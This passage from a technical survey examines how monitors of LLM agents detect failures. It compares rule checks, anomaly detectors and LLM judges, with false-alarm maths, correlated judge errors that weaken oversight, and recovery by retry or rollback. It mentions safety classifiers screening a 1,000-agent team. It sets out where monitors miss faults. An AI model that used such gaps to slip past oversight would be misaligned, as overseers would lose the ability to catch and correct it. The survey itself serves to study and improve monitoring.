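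On the research questions in GAIA, the supervisor cut token use by 30%, but the team's success rate on a single attempt was 50.9% with or without it. The percentages work out to 84 correct answers out of 165 in both cases, though with the supervisor the team got two fewer right at the middle level of difficulty and two more at the hardest. One likely reason accuracy did not improve is that the filter responds only to visible symptoms. At step 2 of the git run there was no error, no repetition and no long output, so the filter would not have called the supervisor.

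### Three ways to decide that something is wrong

A monitor can use fixed rules, a statistical model of healthy runs, or a language model. Some systems combine these, as SupervisorAgent does.

| | Fixed rules | Detector trained on healthy runs | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Tool calls, error messages and selected values | Numerical measurements of each step | The text of the steps so far, and usually the task |
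| When it raises an alarm | A step matches a listed pattern | The steps differ too much from its predictions | The model judges that something is wrong |
| Cost | Microseconds per run | Less than a millisecond per step | One model call per check |
| What it tends to miss | Mistakes that look like valid actions | Wrong content that looks plausible | Mistakes that its input doesn't reveal |

### Fixed rules

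In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested a rule-based monitor on agents that used simulated tools, such as a calendar and a weather service. One rule withholds the agent's answer after a second tool error or invalid call. Another withholds an answer that contains a number that doesn't appear in any tool result. The monitor adds negligible delay, taking a median of 7 microseconds per run compared with 3.6 seconds for the language model.

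Gurram created valid-looking mistakes by intercepting the agent's first tool call and changing one argument to a wrong value that the tool would still accept. For example, a request for the weather in London became one for Manchester. The error rule fired on 3.2% of the 374 runs with such a change (about 12 runs) and on 3.5% of runs on the same tasks without one (about 13). The altered call ran normally, so the rule had no error to count. The number rule doesn't catch the mistake either, because Manchester's temperature does appear in a tool result.

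In the runs where the altered call went through and the agent made no invalid calls, 71% of the final answers were wrong, compared with 26% on the same tasks without the change. It was rare for an agent to notice the problem and repeat the call correctly.

The monitor looked more useful when Gurram counted how many wrong answers reached the user. For GPT-4o-mini, it withheld 33.5% of answers and lowered the share of tasks with a wrong answer from 55.8% to 32.8%. But withholding the same number at random would have lowered that share to 37.1% (0.665 × 55.8%), so only about 4 of the 23 points came from choosing the right answers to withhold. Even that advantage disappeared under a stricter scoring method. Of 186 tasks on which the monitor withheld an answer, the agent had failed 100 when it ran without the monitor, whereas a random choice of 186 tasks would have included about 130 such failures.

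A rule can catch a valid-looking mistake if it has something to compare it with. Gurram suggests comparing the city or patient in a tool call with the one in the user's request. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* applies a similar idea to data. Without calling a model, its monitor checks for sudden jumps in the number of rows, spikes in missing values and excessive cost. It can then issue a warning, or pause, abort or retry the work. A rule about row counts can detect a faulty filter that drops 95% of the rows without causing an error message. But someone has to choose the threshold, and on some tasks dropping 95% of the rows is correct.

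Rules can also describe how the work should proceed. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LivePlan, a monitor for agents that fix software bugs. LivePlan represents a run as a graph of actions and a sequence of phases, such as finding the bug, reproducing it, patching it and testing the patch. It looks for ten patterns. Three are skipped phases, such as submitting a patch without testing it. Two are loops of repeated reasoning or actions, four are long stretches in a single phase, and one is a return to an earlier action.

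An agent can follow the right procedure and still write the wrong fix. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran LivePlan with a different coding agent on 300 bug-fixing tasks. The agent failed 152 of them, and in 35 of those failures (23%) none of LivePlan's rules fired. In these runs the agent had changed the wrong part of the code, written a faulty repair or fixed only part of the problem. Rules fired in the other 117 failed runs, but they may not have found the cause, since a loop may be a late consequence of an earlier mistake.

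### Detectors trained on healthy runs

A developer can train a detector on successful runs and have it flag runs that look different, without listing faults in advance. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes each step t by a list of numbers, x_t, which has 43 entries in the basic version. They represent the step's text, the model's uncertainty about its tokens, the tool the agent used, the step's duration, the output's length and whether there was an error.

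The detector predicts each step from the ones before it. A network with fixed random connections combines each new step x_t with its memory of earlier steps into a summary, h_t. The detector predicts x_{t+1} as a weighted sum of the numbers in h_t and x_t. Training sets only the weights in this sum, using healthy runs, and takes about 1.7 seconds. During monitoring, the detector measures the difference between each step and its prediction, relative to the usual prediction errors on healthy runs.

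One surprising step may mean nothing, and a run can also go wrong gradually without any single step standing out. The detector therefore uses a cumulative sum:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − κ)

Here z_t is the surprise at step t, scaled so that it averages about zero on healthy runs, and κ is a small allowance subtracted at every step. On a healthy run the sum S keeps falling back to zero. Suppose κ is 0.5 and the alarm goes off when S exceeds 4. If each step has a surprise of 1.2, S grows by 0.7 per step and passes 4 at the sixth step. A detector that required a single step with a surprise of 3 would never raise an alarm on this run.

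Dubey keeps separate sums for the text, the token uncertainty and the actions, and uses the highest, so that a change in one isn't diluted by the others. The alarm threshold comes from healthy runs that the detector didn't train on. For a 5% false alarm rate, it is the level that only 5% of those runs ever exceed.

The study covers 2,823 runs, and Dubey counts 770 of them as runs of live agents using real tools. Most of the faults were injected, so Dubey knew when each one began. The table shows the detection rates across nine datasets, not all of which contained every fault.

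| Injected fault | Share of faulty runs detected |
|---|---:|
| Repeated actions | 48–100% |
| A series of tool errors | 17–100% |
| Sudden change of goal | 66–86% in four of five datasets |
| Malformed data in a tool result | 5–50% |
| Wrong document returned by a tool | 0–20% |

The detector detects unusual behaviour well but bad content poorly, because an agent that receives the wrong document may read and summarise it exactly as it would the right one. Dubey added nine measurements of the content, such as whether a result is relevant to the query and whether its format is valid. Detection of corrupted content rose from 27% to 58% of 313 runs. But a wrong number in the right format still looks normal, and Dubey concludes that catching it requires an outside reference.

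A cumulative sum also needs time to build up. When a run continued for at least nine steps after the fault, the detector's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher than that of a simpler detector that looked at each step by itself. When three or fewer steps were left, the difference was 9 points. On a public collection of 1,882 runs from other agents, the detector gave failed runs higher scores than healthy ones 74.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But with the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught 4.8% of the failures. In 61% of the failures, the run ended within three steps of the fault.

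Two further results suggest that detection would be worse in ordinary use. A detector calibrated on one model did no better than chance on another until Dubey recalibrated it on healthy runs from the new model. A company would therefore need new healthy runs whenever it changed its agent's model. In a separate set of 30 runs, 11 failed without an injected fault, and the detector scored these no higher than the healthy ones. Seven of the 11 had stopped without an answer, and a five-line check for an empty or unfinished final step caught all seven.

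Exact checks also did better than the trained detector on a larger set of runs. One check recomputes the total in the agent's answer from the tool results, and another confirms that the agent made every call the task required. Together they caught 96% of failures and flagged none of the 63 sound runs, while the detector caught 54% and flagged 11. On 120 later runs, the unchanged checks caught 93% of failures and again raised no false alarms. But they work only if someone can specify the required calls and calculations in advance, and the total can't be checked until the agent has answered.

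These checks, not the trained detector, flagged the runs in Dubey's main test of repair. The harness returned 55 failed runs to the last step where the agent had gathered facts and resumed them from there. Without further help, the agent succeeded in 16% of these reruns. When the harness also showed the agent which check had failed, but not the correct values, the agent succeeded in 45%. Reruns with this feedback raised the success rate across all 120 runs from 52% to 73%. In a separate test with injected faults, going back didn't help when a tool was broken, because the tool returned the same bad result.

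### Language models as monitors

A language model can read the agent's reasoning and compare it with the task, which neither of the other kinds of monitor can do directly. Zhao and colleagues tested how much this helps by using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the monitor that looked for runs already past their lock-in. It judged 2,659 partial runs, cut from the 600 full runs at various points.

The monitor received only the task's name in one version of the test, and both the name and the task's main requirements in the other. Precision was 82%. Recall was 18.2% with only the name and 28.8%, the figure mentioned earlier, with the requirements added. The gain in recall depended on the cause of the decisive error.

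| Cause of the decisive error | Recall with the task name only | Recall with the requirements |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ignored a requirement | 3% | 22% |
| Lacked knowledge or ability | 12% | 30% |
| Acted on a false assumption | 15% | 32% |
| Met an obstacle in the environment | 38% | 42% |

Some failures are visible in the agent's behaviour, such as repeated attempts to reach a server that is down. Others are mistakes only because the result differs from what the user asked for. If a task calls for a list with the newest entries first and the agent puts the oldest first, every command works, and nothing in the trace looks wrong to a monitor that hasn't seen the requirement. Exact checks are appealing partly because each one is a requirement that a developer has already written down.

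Even with the requirements, the monitor missed 78% of the failures in which the agent had ignored one. A newer model might find more, since newer models have done better at failure attribution. The monitor also had to rely on the trace and could not inspect the machine. Liu and colleagues note that reliable judging may require an agent with its own tools, which would cost much more.

The warnings also came late. The median lead time was zero, so the typical flag came at lock-in, and only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures were flagged earlier. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the monitor mostly confirms failures and rarely anticipates them. This is partly because they asked the monitor to judge whether lock-in had already happened, and even a perfect monitor would have had a lead time of zero on that question. Asking whether the latest step was a mistake might have produced earlier warnings, though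 perhaps more false ones.

Language models and trained detectors miss different faults. Dubey had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge a sample of steps from runs with injected faults. It detected 55% of the faults, including all 21 changes of goal but only 18% of the corrupted data cases. On the same dataset, the trained detector caught all of the corrupted data. This suggests using both, but the result comes from a single dataset, and on others the detector was much worse at finding bad content.

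### When to call the model

A language model that checks every step of a run can cost more than the agent it monitors. A cheap detector can save money by deciding when to call the model. In a simulation by Dubey, this took 6% as many model calls as checking every step but kept only 43% of the detections. Dubey had expected it to keep about 82%, based on a hypothetical model that caught 90% of faults. The 43% figure uses the accuracy measured for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

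Developers can also call the model at fixed intervals, but its advice may then come too late. Liu and colleagues describe a coding agent that received advice every five steps. At step 10 the agent opened the code that contained the bug, but the advisor wrongly concluded that the agent hadn't found the bug and told it to keep exploring. After step 15 the advisor suggested a patch, but the agent had already decided to stop, and it submitted its work without fixing anything.

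Liu and colleagues also argue that a model asked to both diagnose a run and give advice will tend to find a problem even when there isn't one. LivePlan therefore uses fixed rules to decide whether the run is in trouble, and a language model suggests the next step only if it is. The table compares this design with three alternatives on a set of hard software tasks, with average costs per task in brackets.

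| Agent's model | No monitor | Standard message when a rule fires | Model's advice every five steps | Model's advice when a rule fires |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V3 | 21.8% ($0.05) | 25.0% ($0.11) | 28.8% ($0.12) | 34.1% ($0.15) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% ($0.78) | 18.9% ($0.98) | 26.1% ($0.84) | 28.4% ($1.04) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 52.5% ($0.24) | 54.2% ($0.23) | 54.5% ($0.32) | 58.0% ($0.24) |

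Advice triggered by rules worked best for all three models, beating regular advice by 2.3 to 5.3 percentage points, although it cost more for two of them. The smaller leads could be due to chance, since Bjarnason and colleagues found that one agent's score on a similar benchmark can vary by that much from run to run.

Most of the improvement over no monitor seems to come from the advice rather than detection alone. The advisor was always a stronger model than the agent, so it could help with the task itself as well as point out mistakes. Standard messages contained no such help and added only 1.7 to 5.8 points.

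Wang and colleagues measured how much the interval between checks matters. They gave a coding agent based on GPT-5-mini a monitor based on the stronger GPT-5.2, which checked the agent's work every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps. Of the 155 tasks the agent had failed without a monitor, it solved 37 with checks every 3 steps and 22 with checks every 15. Of the 145 tasks it had solved without a monitor, it solved at least 128 again at every interval.

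Results vary between runs even without a monitor, so the 22 extra successes at the longest interval may be mostly luck, as may the 17 or fewer losses among previously solved tasks. The difference between 37 and 22 is better evidence that frequent checks help when a task is going badly. Frequent checks also use more tokens, about 700,000 per task in this group compared with 490,000.

Their own monitor, Cadence, adjusts the interval between checks during the run. At each check, a language model reads the steps since the last one and the agent's proposed next action. If the run looks healthy or has only minor problems, the action goes ahead, the model adds some advice, and the next interval gets longer, up to a maximum. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, the harness discards the action, prompts the agent for a new one, and resets the interval to its starting value.

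Suppose the interval starts at 3 steps and grows by 2 after each good check, up to 9. On a healthy run, the checks come at steps 3, 8, 15 and 24. If the check at step 24 finds a serious problem, the interval returns to 3 and the next check comes at step 27. A fixed interval of 3 would have used eight checks by step 24 instead of four. But with the growing interval, a mistake at step 16 goes unseen for eight steps.

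With Cadence, one coding agent solved 76 more of 300 tasks than without a monitor, and another solved 47 more. Cadence uses one model to both judge and advise, which Liu and colleagues warn against, yet it led to more solved tasks than any other monitor in the comparison. LivePlan seems to have helped little here. The agent failed 152 tasks with it and 155 without a monitor, apparently using the same model. LivePlan's rules may depend on the agent it was designed for, which is instructed to work through the phases in order.

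### Checking the work of 1,000 agents

Monitoring is harder in a large team, where nobody can read every trace. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) is Anthropic's account of 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent assigned work to the other 999. A classifier screened every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed every action offline. Anthropic used both as safety controls, so they aren't evidence of how well a monitor catches honest mistakes.

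The main protection against mathematical mistakes was Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Each agent checked its proofs with Lean before submitting them to the shared project, where a grader checked them again. A helper could waste hours on a bad idea, but it couldn't pass a false result to the others as a finished proof. The team also didn't have to decide what to prove, because Anthropic supplied the definitions and the 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself.

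Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether the project still needs it. In Anthropic's earlier work on the theorem, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. A shared graph solved this by linking each statement to the smaller ones it depended on, so any agent could look up which pieces were ready to work on. In the later run, the 1,000 agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work.

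## How often monitors are wrong

A monitor that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it flags 2% of sound steps and its alarms are independent. It would then flag 64% of sound 50-step runs at least once (1 − 0.98^50). To flag only 5% of them, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per step.

In practice, false alarms probably cluster, because whatever makes one step look odd often makes the next look odd too. In the extreme case, where a monitor flags every step in 2% of sound runs and nothing in the rest, its false alarm rate is 2% both per step and per run. A developer can't work out one rate from the other, so finding the per-run rate means counting the sound runs that set off an alarm.

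If the alarms were independent, waiting for two in a row would cut the share of sound runs that get flagged from 64% to about 2%. It would also delay every real alarm by a step, which matters because the median gap between the decisive error and lock-in is one step.

A trained monitor can keep the false-alarm rate per run low. *AgentForesight* (2026) reports that its monitor for multi-agent teams flagged 4 of 169 safe runs, or 2.4%. In one of the four, the agents were solving an algebra problem whose answer was 11. A verifying agent recorded a mismatch between 13 and 11, and the monitor treated it as a decisive error, but the agent redid the calculation at the next step and got 11. All three false alarms on mathematics problems followed this pattern.

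A monitor can flag a real error that the agent would have fixed without help. Zhao and colleagues found that the agent had recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful terminal runs they studied, so a monitor that caught every error would have interrupted most of the successful runs.

### Judges that flag too much or too little

Rahman and colleagues also scored their six judges on whether a finished run contains any mistake, which is a simpler question than where the first one is. The table gives the results for software tasks. The last column follows from the number of runs in the test set, 306 with a marked mistake and 294 without.

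| Judge | Recall | Precision | Implied false alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.0% | 60.9% | 55% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 73.6% | 58.2% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.6% | 60.3% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66.2% | 63.7% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.1% | 65.3% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 66.0% | 17% |

GPT-5.5, for example, flagged 251 of the 306 faulty runs. Its precision was 60.9%, so it flagged 412 runs in total, including 161 of the 294 sound runs, a false alarm rate of 55%.

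Recall and the false alarm rate both fall from the top of the table to the bottom, which suggests that the judges differ mainly in how readily they flag a run. Recall exceeds the false alarm rate by 27 or 28 percentage points for GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 flags far fewer runs, and its gap is only 15 points.

Some of these false alarms may be real mistakes that the annotators missed. The two annotators agreed well but not perfectly on whether a run contained a mistake (kappa = 0.77). However, labeling errors are unlikely to account for a false alarm rate of 55%.

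Rahman and colleagues' F1 scores are weak evidence for their conclusion that failures are much easier to detect in computer use than in software work. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, reached 88% for computer use and 70% for software, but 541 of the 721 computer-use runs contained a mistake. A judge that flagged every one of those runs without reading it would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 75% and an F1 score of 86%. The six judges were not far from flagging every run, as their false alarm rates on these tasks work out at between 51% and 79%.

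On software tasks, flagging everything would get an F1 score of 67.5%, and only GPT-5.5 did better. The judges were more skilled on science tasks, where the best F1 score was 80%, compared with 54% for flagging everything. Their false alarm rates on those tasks were between 0% and 23%, although the science set has only 102 runs, most of them short.

### When failures are rare

About half of the software runs in this test contained a mistake. In a workflow where only 10% of runs contain one, most flags would be wrong. Precision is πR/(πR + (1 − π)F), where π is the share of faulty runs, R is recall and F is the false alarm rate. For 1,000 runs, 100 of them faulty, the rates in the table give these results.

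| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Sound runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 493 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32 | 153 | 17% |

A developer who inspected runs at random would find a fault in one out of ten. If they inspected only the runs GPT-5.5 flagged, they would find a fault in one out of seven, and with Claude Opus 4.6, in about one out of six. For half of GPT-5.5's flags to be right, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 55% to about 9%.

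This calculation assumes that the judges would have the same recall and false alarm rate on the new workflow. They might do better, since a workflow that rarely fails probably has easier tasks, and sound runs may be easier to recognize on those tasks. Newer judges may also do better. But at the same rates, the share of flags that are right falls as failures become rarer. If only 1% of runs were faulty, fewer than 2% of either judge's flags would be right.

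Monitors also miss many failures. In the 95 failed multi-agent runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, an agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in only 31%. This sample excludes runs that succeeded because a deviation was flagged in time.

### Alarms with an error budget

A developer can limit false alarms over a whole run by basing the alarm on accumulated evidence. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, LeBet, which has a mathematical guarantee.

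LeBet works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that the run is sound. A rule examines each step, for example by checking whether the agent has repeated an action that failed before. Let X_s be 1 if the rule fires at step s and 0 if it doesn't, and let p₀ be a ceiling on how often the rule fires, on average, in a sound run. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets at every step that the rule will fire more often than p₀. After t steps, the gambler has

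E_t = ∏_{s=1}^{t} e^{λX_s} / (1 − p₀ + p₀e^λ)

The number λ sets the size of the bets, and the alarm goes off when E_t reaches 1/α.

Suppose p₀ is 0.2 and e^λ is 4. The denominator is then 1.6, so the gambler's money is multiplied by 2.5 when the rule fires and by 0.625 when it doesn't. If the rule has a 20% chance of firing at each step, the game is fair, because 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning one unit into 20 is at most 5%. So with α = 0.05, at most 5% of such runs set off the alarm, whether they have 50 steps or 500. If the rule fires on half the steps, the money grows by about 25% per step and reaches 20 after 13 or 14 steps.

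The formula reacts slowly to mistakes that come late in a run. After 20 sound steps in which the rule fired four times, the gambler has 0.02 units left. If the money then grew by 25% per step, it would take about 31 steps to reach 20. Dubey's cumulative sum avoids this because it can't fall below zero.

The rule will fire more often than p₀ allows in some share ε₀ of sound runs, so the chance of a false alarm in a sound run is at most α + ε₀. This bound holds for a fixed rule and a known p₀. LeBet has to learn both from past runs, which requires two more assumptions.

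The monitor's error guarantees depend on two assumptions. The first is that future runs resemble past ones, both among runs that need intervention and among runs that don't. A new model or a different mix of tasks could break this assumption. The second is that the learned monitor is stable, so that swapping some of the training runs for others wouldn't much change how often it fires. The proof checker Lean has verified the proofs, so any doubt concerns these assumptions. If learning adds 2 percentage points of error, setting α to 1% limits false alarms to 3% of sound runs, and setting it to 5% limits them to 7%. With a smaller α, the monitor also catches fewer failures.

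Chen and colleagues tested the monitor LeBet on a coding agent built on a small model, Ministral 3 8B. LeBet learned from 180 runs and could stop a run only from step 50 onward. On 120 new runs, it stopped 29 of the 98 that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded. The agent used 34% fewer tokens, and 21.6% of the runs LeBet let finish succeeded, up from 18.3% without the monitor.

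This is a weak test of the guarantee. The researchers set α to 1% and ε₀ to 10%. The observed false alarm rate was 13.6%, but with only 22 sound runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 35%. The training data contained only 34 sound runs, which by the paper's simpler and looser formula is too few to guarantee a false alarm rate below about 36% with 95% confidence, even if the learned monitor is perfectly stable. The monitor's precision was high (29 of its 32 alarms were correct), but this also depends on the agent failing 82% of the time. At a 10% failure rate, the same monitor would have a precision of 19%.

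### When monitors miss the same faults

How many more faults a second monitor catches depends on how much its misses overlap with the first's. If two monitors each miss 30% of faults and their misses are independent, both miss the same fault 9% of the time. If they miss exactly the same faults, the share missed by both is still 30%. In between, that share is 9% plus 21% times the correlation between their misses.

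The second monitor also adds false alarms. If each monitor flags 5% of sound runs, the two together can flag up to 10%. A developer could instead act only when both raise an alarm, but the pair would then miss 51% of faults if their misses were independent.

Language models share more mistakes than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On the first, which had 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. On the second, which had 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, including those from different companies.

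*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar models are after correcting for their accuracy. The correction is needed because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if they are independent. The measure is (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp), where c_obs is the observed agreement and c_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. It is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical ones. Across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

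All nine judges in a study by Goel and colleagues also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the same questions (51% against 41%). A likely reason, described by Kim and colleagues, is that a judge that would give a wrong answer itself will mark that answer correct when another model gives it.

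Choosing the same wrong answer is slightly different from missing the same fault. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and some answers marked wrong may be correct because the answer key is mistaken. Two studies from 2026 are more relevant because they measure whether judges make mistakes on the same items.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave nine judges the same 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shops. The average correlation was 0.36 overall, 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula above, two monitors that each miss 30% of faults would both miss about 20% if they came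 from the same family and 16% if they came from different ones.

Both studies convert the correlation ρ into a number of independent votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 count as 2.2 votes, and 21 judges with a correlation of 0.36 count as 2.6. Adding judges can't raise this number above 1/ρ, which is 2.8 votes in the second case. The panel of 21 still did better than any of its judges did alone, but its advantage came mostly from the variety of model families.

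Unlike these four studies, *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) used agent runs. It compared three very different checks: a rule checker, a check for missing support, and an alarm trained on the outcomes of runs. The published counts imply about 456 runs, 231 of them failures. The rule checker and the trained alarm flagged 131 of the same runs, close to the 136 expected if their flags were independent.

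But independence alone doesn't make a check useful, since coin flips are independent too. The rule checker flagged 77% of the failed runs and 71% of the successful ones, so its flags did little to predict whether a run would fail. The support check flagged a larger share of successful runs than of failed ones. Flags on successful runs may still be correct, because an agent can break a rule and complete the task anyway. The trained alarm caught 70% of the failures and flagged 10% of the successes. These counts don't show whether the other two checks found the failures that the alarm missed, which a developer who wanted to combine the checks would need to know.

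### Hard tasks and bad runs

A monitor can score well on a benchmark without detecting anything wrong in the runs it watches. Some tasks fail far more often than others, so a monitor that recognises hard tasks will flag many failures. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that gave every attempt at the first task a failure risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a risk of 0.9 would score well without looking at any of the runs.

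Researchers often score such predictors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run is assigned a higher risk than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5. This predictor scores 0.9 over all 20 runs but 0.5 within either task, because it assigns the same risk to all ten attempts at a task. It therefore can't help a developer decide which of those attempts to interrupt.

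The usual score hides this because it depends almost entirely on comparisons between tasks. The overall score is w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_cross, where w is the share of pairs of one failed and one successful run that come from the same model attempting the same task, A_within is the score on those pairs, and A_cross is the score on all other pairs. In the example w is 18%, but in the main collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied it is less than 0.07%. On 80,036 coding runs, a predictor that used only the failure rate of each model on each task scored 0.945 overall and 0.5 within tasks. The reported overall scores of published monitors that read the runs are 0.85 to 0.94.

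Within tasks, real early-warning systems did little better than chance. The researchers tested two released systems, a reconstruction of a third, their own predictors, and probes of models' activations. Over the first few turns, within-task scores were mostly between 0.50 and 0.55. EarlyEval, one of the released systems, scored 0.72 overall before the agent had done anything, which it could only have achieved by recognising difficult tasks. Dubey's detector, the other released system, scored between 0.44 and 0.55 overall through the first 30 steps, and 0.55 to 0.57 within tasks later on.

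Monitors may be able to detect mistakes despite their low early scores, because a monitor that reads only the first five turns often has to predict a mistake the agent hasn't yet made. In the failed terminal runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the median decisive error came at step 7. On one set of coding runs by older Llama models, the within-task score rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty. On runs by a stronger coding model, it stayed near 0.5 throughout the first twenty turns. In a third collection, which covered 17 models, failures were harder to predict for more capable models, with scores ranging from 0.83 for the weakest to below 0.5 for the two strongest.

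The experiment also didn't include a language model that compares the agent's work with the task's requirements, which might do better.

To estimate how good an early monitor must be, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated stopping runs after five turns, using the recorded costs and outcomes of 500 programming tasks. Stopping early increased the number of tasks solved within a fixed budget only when the monitor's within-task score reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. A monitor that offers advice instead of ending the run could probably be less accurate, since a false alarm would do less harm.

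A fair test would measure how well the monitor separates failed from successful runs of the same task by the same model, and would report that score next to the overall one. It would also include a baseline that never sees the run, to show how much of the overall score comes from the task alone. The monitor should read a fixed number of steps, not the first quarter of each run, because a run's length isn't known until it ends. In the reconstructed system, using the first quarter raised the overall score from 0.57 to 0.63, mostly because the cut-off revealed the run's final length.

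Such a test takes many runs, because each task must be repeated and only tasks with both successes and failures count. In the three main collections, between 22% and 28% of the combinations of model and task qualified. LeBet's test used one run for each of 300 tasks, so it can't show whether the 29 failed runs that the monitor stopped had gone wrong in some visible way or were just attempts at hard tasks.

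## What can be done after a fault is flagged

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed multi-agent runs. In 34 of them, someone or something responded to a problem, usually with a retry or a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the wrong belief, file or message, and only four removed part of it. According to the study, restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agents would have repeated it. In the remaining four, the error had reached shared state that a local restore doesn't cover.

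Nobody tested these judgements with reruns. The figure of 56 may be too high because a restored agent samples its plan again and might write a better one.

| Response | What it can fix | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Retry the action | Temporary faults and unlucky samples | Wrong arguments and wrong beliefs |
| Make a new plan | A poor choice of next steps | The belief behind the old plan |
| Restore an earlier state | Damaged files and recent entries in the prompt | Effects on outside systems, and earlier mistakes |
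| Correct the false belief | The source of further wrong steps | Files and messages already based on it |
| Stop | Further damage and cost | The unfinished task and any damage already done |
| Ask a person | Missing information or permission | Faults the person doesn't notice |

### Retries and new plans

Whether a retry helps depends on the error. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) sorts tool errors by the correct next action. A dropped connection should resolve itself, so the agent can repeat the call. If the error message identifies a bad value, the agent should correct the value before retrying. If the agent lacks permission, it should stop and tell the user. Other errors, such as a missing file, have no single correct response.

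A retry can also do damage. Suppose an agent makes a payment and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent can't tell whether the payment went through, and a second attempt may charge the customer twice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites UndoBench, a benchmark in which simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. In another benchmark, LIMBO, the rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4% when every write carried a key that let the receiving service recognise a repeat. This requires the harness to reuse the same key for each retry. If it computes the key from the text of the request, the key will change when the model rewords the request.

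A new plan often fails because the model writes it from the same input, which still contains the wrong belief. In the git run, creating a new repository in /app would have been such a plan.

### Restoring an earlier state

*Planarian* (2026) argues that a restore must keep the agent's machine, any remote systems and the agent's context consistent with one another. In the git run, restoring only the files would leave the prompt describing web pages that no longer existed, while restoring only the prompt would leave the half-built site in /app.

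Restoring everything erases what the agent learned from the failed attempt, so it may make the same mistake again. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the context and the environment together but keeps a memory of earlier attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns that such memories can become false. For example, a note that the home page is finished is no longer true once the harness has removed the page, although a note that the first folder was the wrong one is still useful.

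A local restore can't recall an email or return a payment, because those effects are on systems the harness doesn't control. Sometimes a second action can offset the first, as a refund offsets a payment. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies this idea to agents. The idea comes from databases, where each part of a long transaction has a matching operation that reverses it. But the refund may also fail, and it can't undo anything the customer did in the meantime. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends deciding in advance which actions can be offset fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit permission for those that can't be offset at all.

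*Cordon* (2026) holds back actions that affect outside systems, such as sending an email, until the work passes its checks. The software queues the email and discards it if the checks fail. This works only if the checks catch the fault and the agent doesn't need a reply to continue.

A restore would have sufficed in an estimated 35 of 95 runs by agents that mostly answered questions and wrote programs. In 92 of the 95 runs, no action touched a shared or outside system. A restore might suffice less often for agents that handle customers' orders or money.

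### Carrying a diagnosis into the next attempt

Correcting an agent's false belief requires checking it against the facts. In *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), a second agent with full read-only access to a copy of the environment checks the first agent's work against the actual state of the apps. It sends back a critique and, if the work is wrong, a corrected next step. In the git run, such a critic could have looked up the current folder after step 2.

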